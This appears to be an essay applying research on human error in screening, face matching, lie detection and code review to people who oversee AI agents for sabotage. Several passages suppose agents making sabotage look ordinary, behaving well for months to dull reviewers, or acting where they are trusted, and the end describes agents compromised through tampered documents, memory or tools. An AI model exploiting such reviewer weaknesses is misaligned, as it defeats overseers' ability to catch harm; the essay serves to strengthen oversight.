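Radiologists' first impressions of mammograms aren't very dependable. When 39 radiologists gave first impressions of the same mammograms on two occasions, only 13 were consistent enough to meet a minimum standard of reliability, according to *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*. Agreement between radiologists was also poor.

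An experienced programmer may get a similar feeling from a glance at a page of code, though nobody can take in a ten-hour agent session that quickly. The radiologists' results suggest that this feeling is a reason to look more closely, and that a colleague may not share it. Traces also differ from mammograms because a sabotaging agent may make them look normal on purpose.

### Measuring how people use cues

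Psychologists at Macquarie University in Sydney developed a more direct measure of expertise than job titles or years of service. It is a set of computer tasks called EXPERTise, meant to measure cue utilization: how quickly a person picks out the features that matter in a situation and tells them from those that don't. The researchers write a new version for each occupation. Sturman, Wiggins and colleagues (2019), in *Control Room Operators’ Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption*, describe a version for people who run electricity networks, and Nasser, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Cue Utilization and Cognitive Load*, one for phishing, the use of fake emails to trick people into opening a harmful link or file. Both have five tasks:

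1. **Feature identification.** The person looks at a diagram of a substation, or an email, and clicks on the part that worries them most. Faster answers score higher.
2. **Feature recognition.** A diagram appears for 20 to 60 seconds, or an email for one second, and then disappears. The person says what condition the diagram showed, or whether the email was trustworthy. The score is the number of correct answers.
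3. **Feature association.** Two terms, such as "email" and "malware", appear for a second or two, and the person rates how closely they are related. People whose ratings vary more score higher, on the theory that experience sharpens the difference between strong and weak links.
4. **Feature discrimination.** The person decides how to respond to a scenario, such as a hot-air balloon caught in overhead wires, and then rates how much each detail mattered to the decision. Again, more varied ratings score higher.
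5. **Feature prioritisation.** The facts of a problem lie behind labelled buttons, and there is time to open only some of them. People who simply work down the list score lower.

The researchers put the five scores on a common scale and usually divide people into a higher and a lower group. But people score higher on the association and discrimination tasks for making sharp distinctions, whether or not they are correct, so someone with firm but false beliefs about which details matter could do well on both.

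A comparison of expert and novice agent reviewers might show them a page of an agent's trace for a few seconds, or hide the agent's summary, its commands and the test results behind buttons and record which each reviewer opens first. The designers would need to know beforehand which cues indicate sabotage.

Sturman and colleagues tested 38 controllers from four Australian electricity control rooms. During two 20-minute sessions in an ordinary working day, each controller wore a sensor above the right eyebrow that measured oxygen in the front of the brain, a sign of mental effort. In the first session, oxygenation rose from its resting level by 1.1% in the higher-scoring group and 2.2% in the lower-scoring group, and the figures were similar in the second. Years of service did not explain the difference. The lower-scoring group had worked in power distribution for longer on average, 22 years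 against 16, though this gap could be due to chance.

Sturman and colleagues did not measure whether the controllers noticed faults. Lower effort could leave a person with more attention for rare events, which would matter to someone who watches agents for a whole shift. But lower effort could also mean the person was checking less.

Phishing is closer to sabotage, because the sender wants a harmful message to look ordinary. Nasser and colleagues had 50 students judge 45 phishing and 45 genuine emails while directing trains in a simple simulation. Students who scored in the top half on EXPERTise averaged 54% on the email task, against 46% for the rest. Making the train task harder did not change the results. When asked what had made them suspicious, both groups named the same kinds of cue, so the higher scorers could not describe what gave them their advantage.

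This is weak evidence. Nasser and colleagues define the score as phishing emails correctly identified out of all emails answered, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 54% when only half the emails were phishing. If the score is instead the share of correct answers, both groups scored close to chance. The EXPERTise tasks also asked people to judge phishing emails, so the study partly shows that people who do well on one phishing test do well on another. The researchers also acknowledge that real inboxes contain far fewer phishing emails than genuine ones.

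The best evidence that the battery measures something general comes from people learning a new skill. In the first experiment of *Trait-based cue Utilization and initial skill acquisition* (Wiggins, Brouwers and colleagues, 2014), 51 students who had never used a flight simulator took a shorter version of the battery about driving, then practised landing a light aircraft. By the fourth landing, the higher-scoring group touched down an average of 0.37 km from the target, and the lower-scoring group 0.53 km. Driving experience accounted for about twice as much of the variation as the cue score.

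In the second experiment, 50 students practised flying a simulated drone. The cue score alone explained about 20% of the variation in how often they took off successfully, and adding driving experience explained no more of it. Of the 50 students, 31 landed successfully three times in a row, and each additional point on the standardised cue score multiplied the odds of doing so by about five.

These results suggest that some people pick up cues faster than others in fields that are new to them. Almost every reviewer of AI agents is a beginner, since the agents are recent and companies keep replacing them with new ones. However, landing an aircraft depends on hand-eye coordination, and the result is visible immediately. Wiggins and colleagues also did not test general intelligence, which might explain both the cue scores and the learning.

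### Twenty years of checking passports

*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) tested 49 officers at the Sydney Passport Office. Their job seems like ideal training for spotting impostors, and they had on average more than eight years' experience; some had over twenty. In the first test, students brought identity cards to the desks of 30 officers, who had ten seconds to decide whether the photo on the screen showed the person in front of them. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of valid photos and accepted 14% of fraudulent ones.

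Real frauds would be harder to catch, because the photos were only days old and the researchers had to pick each impostor from a diverse group of 17 people of the same sex, whereas a criminal can look for a close double. By the formulas given earlier, the officers' d′ was about 2.6. Because d′ depends on how hard the cases are, this figure should be compared with the d′ of untrained people on the same test, not with that of the experienced pathologists, which was slightly higher.

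On a standard test of matching pairs of photos, the officers scored 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the general population. On another test, which used photos taken years apart, they took much longer than students and were no more accurate overall. Officers with longer service did no better on any of the three tests. The samples were too small to rule out a slight benefit of experience, but a large one would have shown up.

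Nearly all the officers had taken a short course that taught them to compare faces feature by feature. White and colleagues think the officers failed to improve because they rarely found out whether a decision was right, for example whether they had given a passport to an impostor.

Face recognition software doesn't remove the problem. In many passport offices, a program compares each applicant's photo with a large database and shows an officer the most similar faces, in case the applicant already has a passport under another name. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports a test, using real passport photos, of 24 officers who checked such lists about 60 times a day. For each applicant, they saw eight candidates and had to pick out the same person or say that nobody matched. The officers were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained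 people 47.6%. The applicant was missing from half the lists, so always answering "nobody" would have scored 50%.

White and colleagues explain that the software makes the human's task harder, because it searches more than a million photos for the faces most easily confused with the applicant's. Automated monitors of AI agents could have a similar effect. If they settle the easy cases, people will mostly review sessions in which harmless and harmful work look alike, and a reviewer's success on ordinary sessions will be a poor predictor of how well they do on these.

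### Trained examiners and gifted amateurs

The same experiment included seven forensic examiners, specialists who investigate suspected fraud. They scored 69.1%, about 20 percentage points more than the regular officers. They had worked at the passport office for an average of 4.3 years, compared with 8.2 for the regular officers, although two of them had long experience elsewhere. They said "nobody" as often as the regular officers when the applicant was on the list, but they were much less likely to pick the wrong face.

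White and colleagues could not tell what made the examiners better. The office had no formal selection test, but people who thought they were good at the work may have been more likely to stay in it. Examiners also received more training and discussed cases with the specialists they worked alongside, which may have given them some of the feedback that regular officers lacked.

Some people, whom psychologists call super-recognisers, are extremely good with faces without any training. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared 37 of them with 16 forensic examiners, 19 forensic laboratories that answered as teams, and 106 novices, most of them police officers with no professional experience of comparing faces. All took an international proficiency test of 20 difficult pairs of photos. The table also gives results for the lists of eight candidates,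 which seven super-recognisers completed.

| Group | Correct on lists of eight candidates | Score on the forensic proficiency test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48% | 76.2% |
| Regular passport officers | 48% | not tested |
| Forensic examiners | 69% | 91.0% |
| Super-recognisers | 76% | 88.0% |
| Laboratory teams | not tested | 97.4% |

The proficiency score is the chance that a person gives a matching pair a higher rating than a non-matching pair, so guessing would give a score of 50%. On both tests, the small differences between examiners and super-recognisers could be due to chance.

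Forensic face examiners and super-recognisers reach similar scores in different ways. The examiners reported spending almost nine hours on the 20 face pairs, and the super-recognisers about one. On another test, examiners did no better than students when they saw each pair for two seconds, but did better when they had 30 seconds. Super-recognisers were already ahead at two seconds. They also tended to answer "same person", and many of their errors were wrong matches made with high confidence. The examiners never made a wrong match with that much confidence, and they called nearly 10% of the pairs inconclusive, which super-recognisers almost never did. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern, and also that examiners agreed with one another more.

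The effect of time is probably the most useful of these findings for agent oversight. If reviewers' expertise resembles the examiners', it will help an auditor who has days to read a transcript far more than a user who has a few seconds to approve a command. The examiners' habit of answering "inconclusive" would also suit a job in which a wrong accusation is harmful, as long as someone follows up the undecided cases.

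It is unclear whether some people are natural "super-reviewers" of AI agents. Towler and colleagues found that super-recognisers' advantage was more than three times as large on face tests as on tests with other objects, so their ability is fairly specific to faces. In the blood-cell experiment, people with a better memory for unfamiliar objects tended to be better at telling the cells apart, but the correlations were only 0.23 to 0.35. These are also visual abilities, and they may not help much with reviewing an agent's trace, which is mostly reading. Still, the differences between individuals in the passport studies were far larger than any effect of length of service. Some officers in the first study made no errors on a test while others scored below 70%, and such differences remain stable when people retake the same test. A realistic test would therefore help an employer identify good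 reviewers more than a CV would.

### Lie detectors and code reviewers

Professionals seem to be little better than novices at detecting lies, a task that may resemble detecting sabotage more than face matching does, because someone is trying to mislead the observer. Bond and DePaulo combined 206 documents covering 24,483 people who judged whether others were lying. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* reports that they found people were right 54% of the time. People recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, which gives a d′ of about 0.2 and a slight tendency to believe what they heard. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* reports from the same research that people whose jobs should have given them practice, such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists, averaged 54.5%, while novices averaged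 53.3%. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* also concludes that most studies find no advantage for professionals.

Experience changes how professionals feel about their judgments. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* notes that experienced police officers are more confident than new ones, more inclined to doubt what people tell them, and more attached to stereotypes about how liars behave. In *Strong, but Wrong*, officers with longer service rated their own ability to detect lies somewhat higher, although none had been trained in it. Reviewers' ratings of their own ability to catch sabotage may therefore mainly reflect how long they have done the job.

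Some researchers have reported finding people who are unusually good at detecting lies, including groups of secret service agents, but critics attribute those results to chance. If 1,000 people each judged ten statements and had a 54% chance of being right on each, about 20 of them would get nine or more right by luck. Face-matching ability holds up when researchers test the same people again, and anyone who claims to have found a gifted overseer should have to show that the overseer's ability does too.

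Lie detection fails mainly because liars give so few signs that they are lying. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* reports that decades of research have found no reliable non-verbal sign of lying, and quotes an earlier review's conclusion that "the looks and sounds of deceit are faint". Police investigators do better to check a story against documents, phone records or camera footage. Likewise, a reviewer does better to compare an agent's explanations with file changes and server logs than to judge how sincere they sound.

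Searching code for security flaws is much more like an overseer's work. When researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand, none found all seven known vulnerabilities, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, which suggests that the developers differed partly in how readily they flagged things. In another experiment, with 146 people who were mostly developers, how often they reviewed code and how much attention they paid to security when writing it did matter, so the kind of experience may matter more than the amount.

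In *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, Feitelson (2015) reviewed studies of programming in general that compared students with professionals, and found evidence both for and against an effect of experience. He concluded that professional status is only a proxy for ability, because ability varies widely within both groups and the groups overlap considerably.

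Some of the differences he describes would matter for oversight. In one study of recursion, in which a piece of code calls itself, only 3 of 30 novices really understood it, compared with 8 of 9 more experienced programmers. A reviewer without such basic knowledge can't notice that an agent has subtly broken the code. In another study, people used a tool that animates a running program. The more experienced programmers read the code first, formed an idea of what it did, and then ran an animation or two to check, while beginners ran animations to find out what the program did. A reviewer who starts by watching an agent's replay or reading its summary is closer to the beginners' approach.

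### When experience builds skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) offers an explanation for why pathologists improve with experience while passport officers and police officers don't. Klein's research includes many of the interviews with nurses and fire commanders, while Kahneman was known for experiments in which intuition went wrong. They expected to disagree about when to trust experts but mostly agreed. They argue that an intuitive judgment is likely to be good if the environment is predictable enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had the opportunity to learn them, which usually requires prompt and clear feedback.

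People can feel certain of their judgments even when those judgments are poor. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his unit's assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain.

Classifying blood cells meets both conditions, because blasts look different from normal cells and senior colleagues can correct a resident's mistakes. Faces provide enough visual cues for matching, since some people do it almost perfectly, but passport officers seldom get feedback. A person's manner doesn't provide reliable cues to lying, so people would learn little from feedback.

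The explanation is plausible, but these studies don't test it. None of them varied how much feedback professionals received over the years, and it is easy to decide that an occupation had poor feedback after learning that its members did badly. Super-recognisers are highly skilled without special training, so the conditions explain when experience helps but not differences in natural ability.

Researchers in Klein's field usually choose which experts to interview by asking people who work with them, as Kahneman and Klein acknowledge. That may work for fire commanders, whose colleagues can see how far a fire spread. In a passport office, colleagues would probably name the officers with the longest service, who may not be the most accurate.

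### Does sabotage meet the conditions?

Sabotage by AI agents seems at first to lack reliable cues. An agent that knows what reviewers look for can avoid showing it, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance when radiologists learn to recognise it. Companies also replace their models often, so a telltale habit of one agent may be gone in the next. According to Kahneman and Klein, chess masters need about a decade of serious play to learn an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and there are far too few known cases of sabotage for reviewers to learn in the same way.

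Experts can lose their advantage when familiar structure disappears. Robson, Tangen and Searston (2021), in *The effect of expertise, target usefulness and image structure on visual search*, compared 44 fingerprint examiners, who had almost 15 years' experience on average, with 44 novices matched for age, gender and education. Both groups searched for a small fragment of a fingerprint within a larger print. In some trials, the researchers scrambled the rest of the print but left the fragment where it was. The examiners searched more efficiently than the novices only when the print was intact, and even then only for fragments with distinctive features, such as the centre of the print, not for plain stretches of ridges. Expert code reviewers might likewise lose their advantage when harm is hidden in a dull part of the code.

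But a reviewer who knows what normal work looks like doesn't need to know what sabotage looks like, and there is plenty of normal work to learn from. An engineer who has maintained a payment system for years knows which checks belong in it and why, and can see that one is missing even if no agent has ever removed one before. Robson and colleagues' results partly support this, because the examiners' skill depended on the intact pattern around the fragment. A saboteur who wants to look ordinary has to leave most of the ordinary pattern in place, and experts are best at reading that pattern.

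A sense of what is typical helps reviewers notice some kinds of sabotage more than others. Removing a standard check departs from normal work, but choosing a slightly wrong value for a setting that engineers often adjust may not. The reviewer would then have to work out what the value does, which depends more on time and subject knowledge than on a sense of what is typical. Subject knowledge doesn't guarantee success either, since compromised agents have deceived domain experts in experiments.

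Feedback is the harder condition to meet. A reviewer who flags a harmless session will probably learn of the mistake within days, once an investigation clears it, but may never find out about a sabotaged session they approved. Over time, reviewers would learn from this one-sided feedback to flag less, which raises their criterion without improving their sensitivity. Seeded tests can fill part of the gap by letting reviewers see what they missed, though the resulting skill may not last.

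Feedback about ordinary work is much better. Engineers find out within hours or weeks that their understanding was wrong, when code fails its tests or crashes in use. Years of building and repairing a system are therefore likely to make someone better at overseeing agents that work on it, whereas years of only approving agents' work may add little except confidence. Even when a sabotaged change fails visibly, the team may well record it as an honest mistake because it looks like one, and the reviewer who approved it will then learn to watch for carelessness rather than sabotage.

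## Experiments on instructions, rarity and fatigue

Getting to know a system well takes years, but an employer can change a reviewer's instructions in a day. Several experiments have varied the conditions of review rather than the reviewers' expertise. A sentence of instruction made a large difference to what reviewers found. The proportion of bad cases also made a large difference, even for professionals.

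### Telling reviewers what to look for

Interviews suggest that nurses and forecasters who expect trouble notice it earlier, but can't show that the expectation is the reason. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) varied reviewers' expectations. They recruited 150 people online, 62% of whom worked as software engineers, and asked each to review the same 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two security flaws. After certain database errors, it copied the user's email address and unencrypted password into a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

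The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The first group received only general instructions, such as to take the task seriously and to assume that the code passed its tests. The second group also learned that the researchers were interested in security issues, and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups received the same security instructions and a checklist. One group's checklist had 22 questions, adapted from a popular guide by the security foundation OWASP. The other group's had only the seven questions that applied to this code. Both checklists included questions that pointed to the two flaws.

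| Group | People | Found the password in the log | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Same, with the long checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Same, with the short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Braz and colleagues report that the security instructions made people eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but this figure is a ratio of odds. In the first group, 8 people found at least one flaw and 25 found none. In the other three groups together, 84 found at least one and 33 found none, so their odds of success were about eight times higher. The share of people who found at least one flaw tripled, from 24% to 72%. That is still a very large effect for so small a change, although more than half of the people who knew to look for security problems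 missed the password in the log.

The checklists added no measurable benefit, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest one. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 thought it had helped. A checklist can remind people to check how a program protects passwords, but they still need to know which methods are weak. One participant considered MD5, a weak method, and judged it a good choice. A few others ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review.

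The group with general instructions probably resembles most code reviewers. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked 182 practitioners which issues they focused on during reviews, and only nine mentioned security. Once the survey had raised the subject, 111 said they always considered it.

The earlier experiment in which frequent code reviewers did better also had participants look at the code again after a warning. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) first asked the 146 participants to review code without mentioning security. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection flaw, a well-known weakness that lets outsiders interfere with a database through what they type, and 52 found it. The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what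 kind, and 13 of the 28 who had missed the flaw found it. The other 66 participants had a less familiar flaw, in which the program accepted a quantity without checking whether it was negative. Only 14 found it at first, and just 7 of the remaining 52 found it after the warning.

No group reviewed the code again without the warning, so the extra time may explain some of these 20 late discoveries. But the code also contained an ordinary bug that 70 people had missed, and nobody reported it the second time. This suggests the warning did more than make people reread the code.

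Neither experiment reports how often people flagged harmless code, so we can't calculate their sensitivity (d′) or criterion, but the participants' explanations give some idea of both. Among those who found the SQL injection only after the warning, the usual reason was needing a reminder to think about security. Three said they had noticed the problem the first time but hadn't been confident enough to report it. Those three had set their criterion too high, while most of the others hadn't been looking for this kind of problem. Signal detection theory treats each case as a single judgment, but a reviewer of a long document also chooses where to look, and can't become suspicious of a line they never consider. An instruction that directs attention can therefore improve sensitivity to one kind of harm, while perhaps reducing it for others.

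Asking reviewers to look for sabotage by an AI agent would probably help less than asking them to look for security flaws, because it tells them less about where to look. Security flaws fall into known types, which developers who know them can search for. Sabotage in a program's ordinary logic would be more like the unchecked quantity, which most people missed even when they knew something was wrong. Each participant also reviewed only one piece of code, which always contained a flaw. Someone who searches for sabotage every day and never finds any may start to search less carefully.

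### Rare targets are easier to miss

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues showed that people are more likely to miss a target when most of what they check is harmless. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, by Fleck and Mitroff, describes the experiment, in which people searched for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

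Fleck and Mitroff repeated the experiment in 2007 with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool, such as a hammer, among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and fruit. In the ordinary version of the task, people missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 31% when 2% did. False alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06%. By the formulas given earlier, d′ was about 3.7 in both conditions, so people could tell which pictures contained tools equally well. The criterion rose from 0.6 to 1.4, which means they were much more reluctant to report a tool when tools were rare.

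People also stop searching sooner when targets are rare. In one leading account, a person has one threshold for calling an item a target and another for giving up the search, and rarity affects both. The threshold for giving up may matter more to someone reviewing an agent's trace, since a trace can run to thousands of lines and the reviewer has to decide when to stop reading.

Fleck and Mitroff argued that in many of these misses, people had seen the tool but had already pressed "no" out of habit. They let half of their participants press a key to change their previous answer, and this group missed only 10% of the rare tools. A person who approves an agent's commands one after another could easily make the same mistake. A delay of a few seconds before each approved command runs would give them time to withdraw their approval.

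Slips of this kind probably can't explain errors in slower work. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and Fleck and Mitroff expected the effect to matter little to them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, later found a large effect in a real breast-screening service. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 specialists. This raised the share of scans showing cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and nobody reported noticing. The specialists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a single session of about three hours, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12% of the same cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work.

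The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the special session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that a false alarm would not send a healthy woman for more tests, which may have made them more willing to flag scans. They wrongly flagged 27% of healthy scans there and 20% in normal work, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates give a criterion of about −0.3 in the session and 0.2 in normal work, and a d′ of 1.8 and 1.4. So the radiologists may have read the scans slightly less accurately in normal work, besides being more cautious about flagging, but 50 scans of each kind are too few to be sure.

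In experiments, rarity mainly changes the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, and their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices. It was larger in small studies than in big ones, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, so the true average is probably lower. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, and sabotage by agents is probably much rarer than that.

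*The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* covers rarer targets, using data from millions of rounds of a smartphone game about airport screening. Of the 78 forbidden items in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The players seem to have adjusted to the frequency of each item separately. If reviewers of agents do the same, they could miss a type of misconduct they have hardly ever seen, even when misconduct in general is fairly common.

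The effect also appears with malicious email, which is closer to an agent's trace because people have to read it. In one experiment, participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. The researchers described a "prevalence paradox", in which removing more attacks with automatic filters makes people worse at catching those that get through. They also considered whether an attacker could cause this deliberately. An AI agent could do something similar by behaving well for months, and ordinary good behaviour would have the same effect on the reviewer even if unplanned.

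### When rarity makes people flag more

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After the first 200, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This also happened when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it.

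Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in two less abstract tasks. In one, when threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the neutral faces threatening. In the other, participants played members of an ethics board and read 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, they rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In signal detection terms, participants' criterion fell in both tasks as bad cases became rare, whereas in the search experiments it rose.

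Feedback explains much of the difference. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rose much more in search experiments where people learned after each answer whether they were right. Someone who keeps answering "no" and being told this is correct learns that targets are rare. Without feedback, the same person may wonder whether they are saying "no" too often. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested this in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, where people had to tell blast cells from normal blood cells. With feedback, both novices and medical experts became more reluctant to report blast cells when they were rare, though the effect was smaller for experts. Without feedback, rarity made little or no difference to either group.

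People also become reluctant to flag targets if they already know that targets are rare. The breast radiologists received no feedback on each scan but knew that cancer is uncommon, and Fleck and Mitroff told their participants roughly how often tools would appear. This reluctance can persist after the conditions that produced it end. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people who had practised on rare targets with feedback were still reluctant to flag in the following round.

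Reviewers of AI agents know that deliberate sabotage is rare, so they will probably be slow to report it. They may over-report when the question is vaguer, such as whether an agent's behaviour was "concerning". As serious misconduct becomes rarer, they might start to apply the word to minor oversteps they once ignored. A company that counts concerning sessions each month could then see no improvement even if its agents had improved. It could check for this by asking reviewers to re-rate some old sessions.

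Researchers have had little success countering the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven methods, including making two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms, which suggests that they mainly lowered people's criterion for reporting a target. Seeded tests rely on a similar idea.

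### Where the threshold should be

Reluctance to flag rare events can be reasonable. When sabotage is rare, most suspicious-looking sessions are harmless, so it makes sense to require more evidence before flagging one. How much more depends on how harmful missed sabotage is compared with a false alarm.

Let p be the share of sessions that contain sabotage. For any session, the reviewer can ask how many times more likely the evidence would be if the agent were sabotaging the work than if it were not. To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, they should flag the session when this number exceeds

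((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first part is the odds that a session is harmless before anyone has looked at it. The second part lowers the threshold when misses do a lot of harm. The formula comes from comparing the expected loss from flagging a session with the expected loss from passing it, and it assumes that correct decisions cause no loss.

Suppose that 1% of sessions contain sabotage and that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold is then 99 × 1/100, or 0.99, so the reviewer should flag any session whose contents are at least about as likely under sabotage as under honest work. Because the rarity of sabotage and the greater harm of missing it almost exactly cancel out, this reviewer should be about as ready to flag as one for whom half of all sessions contain sabotage and both errors are equally bad.

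The table applies this example to 10,000 sessions, 100 of which contain sabotage. The reviewer is the one from the first section, whose d′ was about 2.5, and each false alarm has a cost of 1.

| Criterion (c) | Sabotage caught, on average | Harmless sessions flagged | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 (reluctant) | 50.0 | 64 | 5,060 |
| 0.40 | 80.0 | 495 | 2,500 |
| 0 (about the best) | 89.3 | 1,060 | 2,130 |
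| −0.50 (eager) | 95.9 | 2,260 | 2,670 |

Even at the best threshold, only about 8% of this reviewer's flags are correct, so a reviewer who is doing well will feel wrong most of the time. Setting the threshold correctly also has limited benefit. A reviewer with the same criterion of 0 but a d′ of 3.5 would reduce the total cost to about 800.

If only 0.1% of sessions contain sabotage, and misses and false alarms do as much harm as before, the threshold rises to about 10. The reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 should then catch only 62% of the sabotage, because the false alarms needed to catch more would do more harm than the extra catches would prevent. A miss would have to do about 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm to bring the threshold back to 1. That may be realistic for an agent with access to a bank's payment system, but not for one that tidies a personal calendar. Nobody knows p for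 current agents, so a company can only estimate the right threshold, and should probably try several values of p.

People don't seem to weigh consequences and rarity as the formula requires. In the experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rarity affected people's searches more than reward did when the two conflicted. People still found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned higher rewards than when all targets earned the same. An employer who wants reviewers to treat a miss as very serious will therefore have to do more than tell them it is. The employer could ask reviewers to rate how suspicious each session looks, then decide which ratings lead to an investigation.

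### Long watches

People who watch for rare signals also get worse as time passes. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Later researchers called this the vigilance decrement. Part of it is a change in criterion, since people learn during the session how rare the signals are and become less willing to report one. Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979 that sensitivity can fall too, when events come quickly and the watcher has to compare each one with something in memory.

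This research applies best to a person who watches an agent's actions scroll past as they happen. That person has to remember what the agent said it would do and compare each new action with it, and sensitivity falls in this kind of task. The research applies less well to someone reading a finished trace. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, while a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A finished trace also stays available, so a tired reader can go back over it, though they may not think to do so.

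Tiredness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the prevalence effect. In Fleck and Mitroff's sessions, which lasted about 80 minutes, half the participants saw the rare targets first and half saw them last, and the order made no systematic difference. The radiologists read 100 mammograms in about three hours and still missed fewer cancers than in their normal work. Shorter shifts may help reviewers who watch agents live, but shorter shifts alone probably won't make reviewers more willing to flag.

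Interruptions may matter as well. In Braz and colleagues' 2022 experiment, people who reported longer interruptions were less likely to find the password in the log, and those who spent longer on the review were more likely to find it. The researchers didn't assign these conditions at random, so more diligent people may have taken longer and avoided interruptions. Neither factor was clearly linked to finding the outdated method, which depended more on knowing that MD5 was weak.

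### The shrinking reward for checking

All these experiments tested people who had agreed to search, but an employee may reasonably decide that searching isn't worth the effort. According to an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that as an AI system becomes more reliable, the person checking it spends more effort on work that is almost always correct, so the employer has to pay more to keep them checking properly.

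An employer who pays reviewers only for the bad cases they catch must pay more per catch as bad cases become rarer. Suppose a careful review catches 80% of bad cases and takes effort that the reviewer values at $10. If 5% of cases are bad, a careful review finds one 4% of the time, so the employer must offer at least $250 per catch. If 0.1% of cases are bad, the employer must offer at least $12,500. A reviewer on a flat wage has no financial reason to do more than glance at each case, and the employer will rarely find out if the reviewer does only that.

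According to Bastani and Cachon, a company in this position might sensibly delay using the more advanced AI, go without human checks and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Reviewers already get little reward. In Braz and Bacchelli's survey, 122 of the 182 practitioners said they received no recognition for reviewing code with security in mind.

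The argument assumes that people check mainly because it pays. Some reviewers care about the work itself, and this kind of motivation helps people find rare targets, according to the title of a 2025 paper, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. A reviewer who earns thousands of dollars for each catch and loses nothing for a false alarm will flag almost everything, so the employer would have to charge for false alarms in some way. The ratio of the two payments would then act as the ratio of costs in the threshold formula.

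Bastani and Cachon recommend AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people can check only where failure is likely. This is sensible for honest mistakes, but a saboteur would do best to act in tasks where the agent has a reputation for reliability, because people would stop checking those.

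## Experiments in which people check the work of AI

People tend to check work too little when a machine has done it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. AI agents may strengthen this bias because they deliver finished work with a fluent explanation. Several recent experiments have tested how well people catch problems in AI systems' work, and which people do it best.

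### Agents turned against their users

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online and gave each of them three of nine realistic tasks to do with an AI agent. In one task, the participant played a manager choosing the best job applicant. In others, they answered email, planned a trip, or had the agent write a report from a patient's depression questionnaire. In every task, the researchers had tampered with something the agent relied on, such as a document it read, its stored information, or one of its tools. The agent then did its job but included something harmful, such as favouring the wrong applicant, overstating the patient's risk, or putting private health details into a flight booking.

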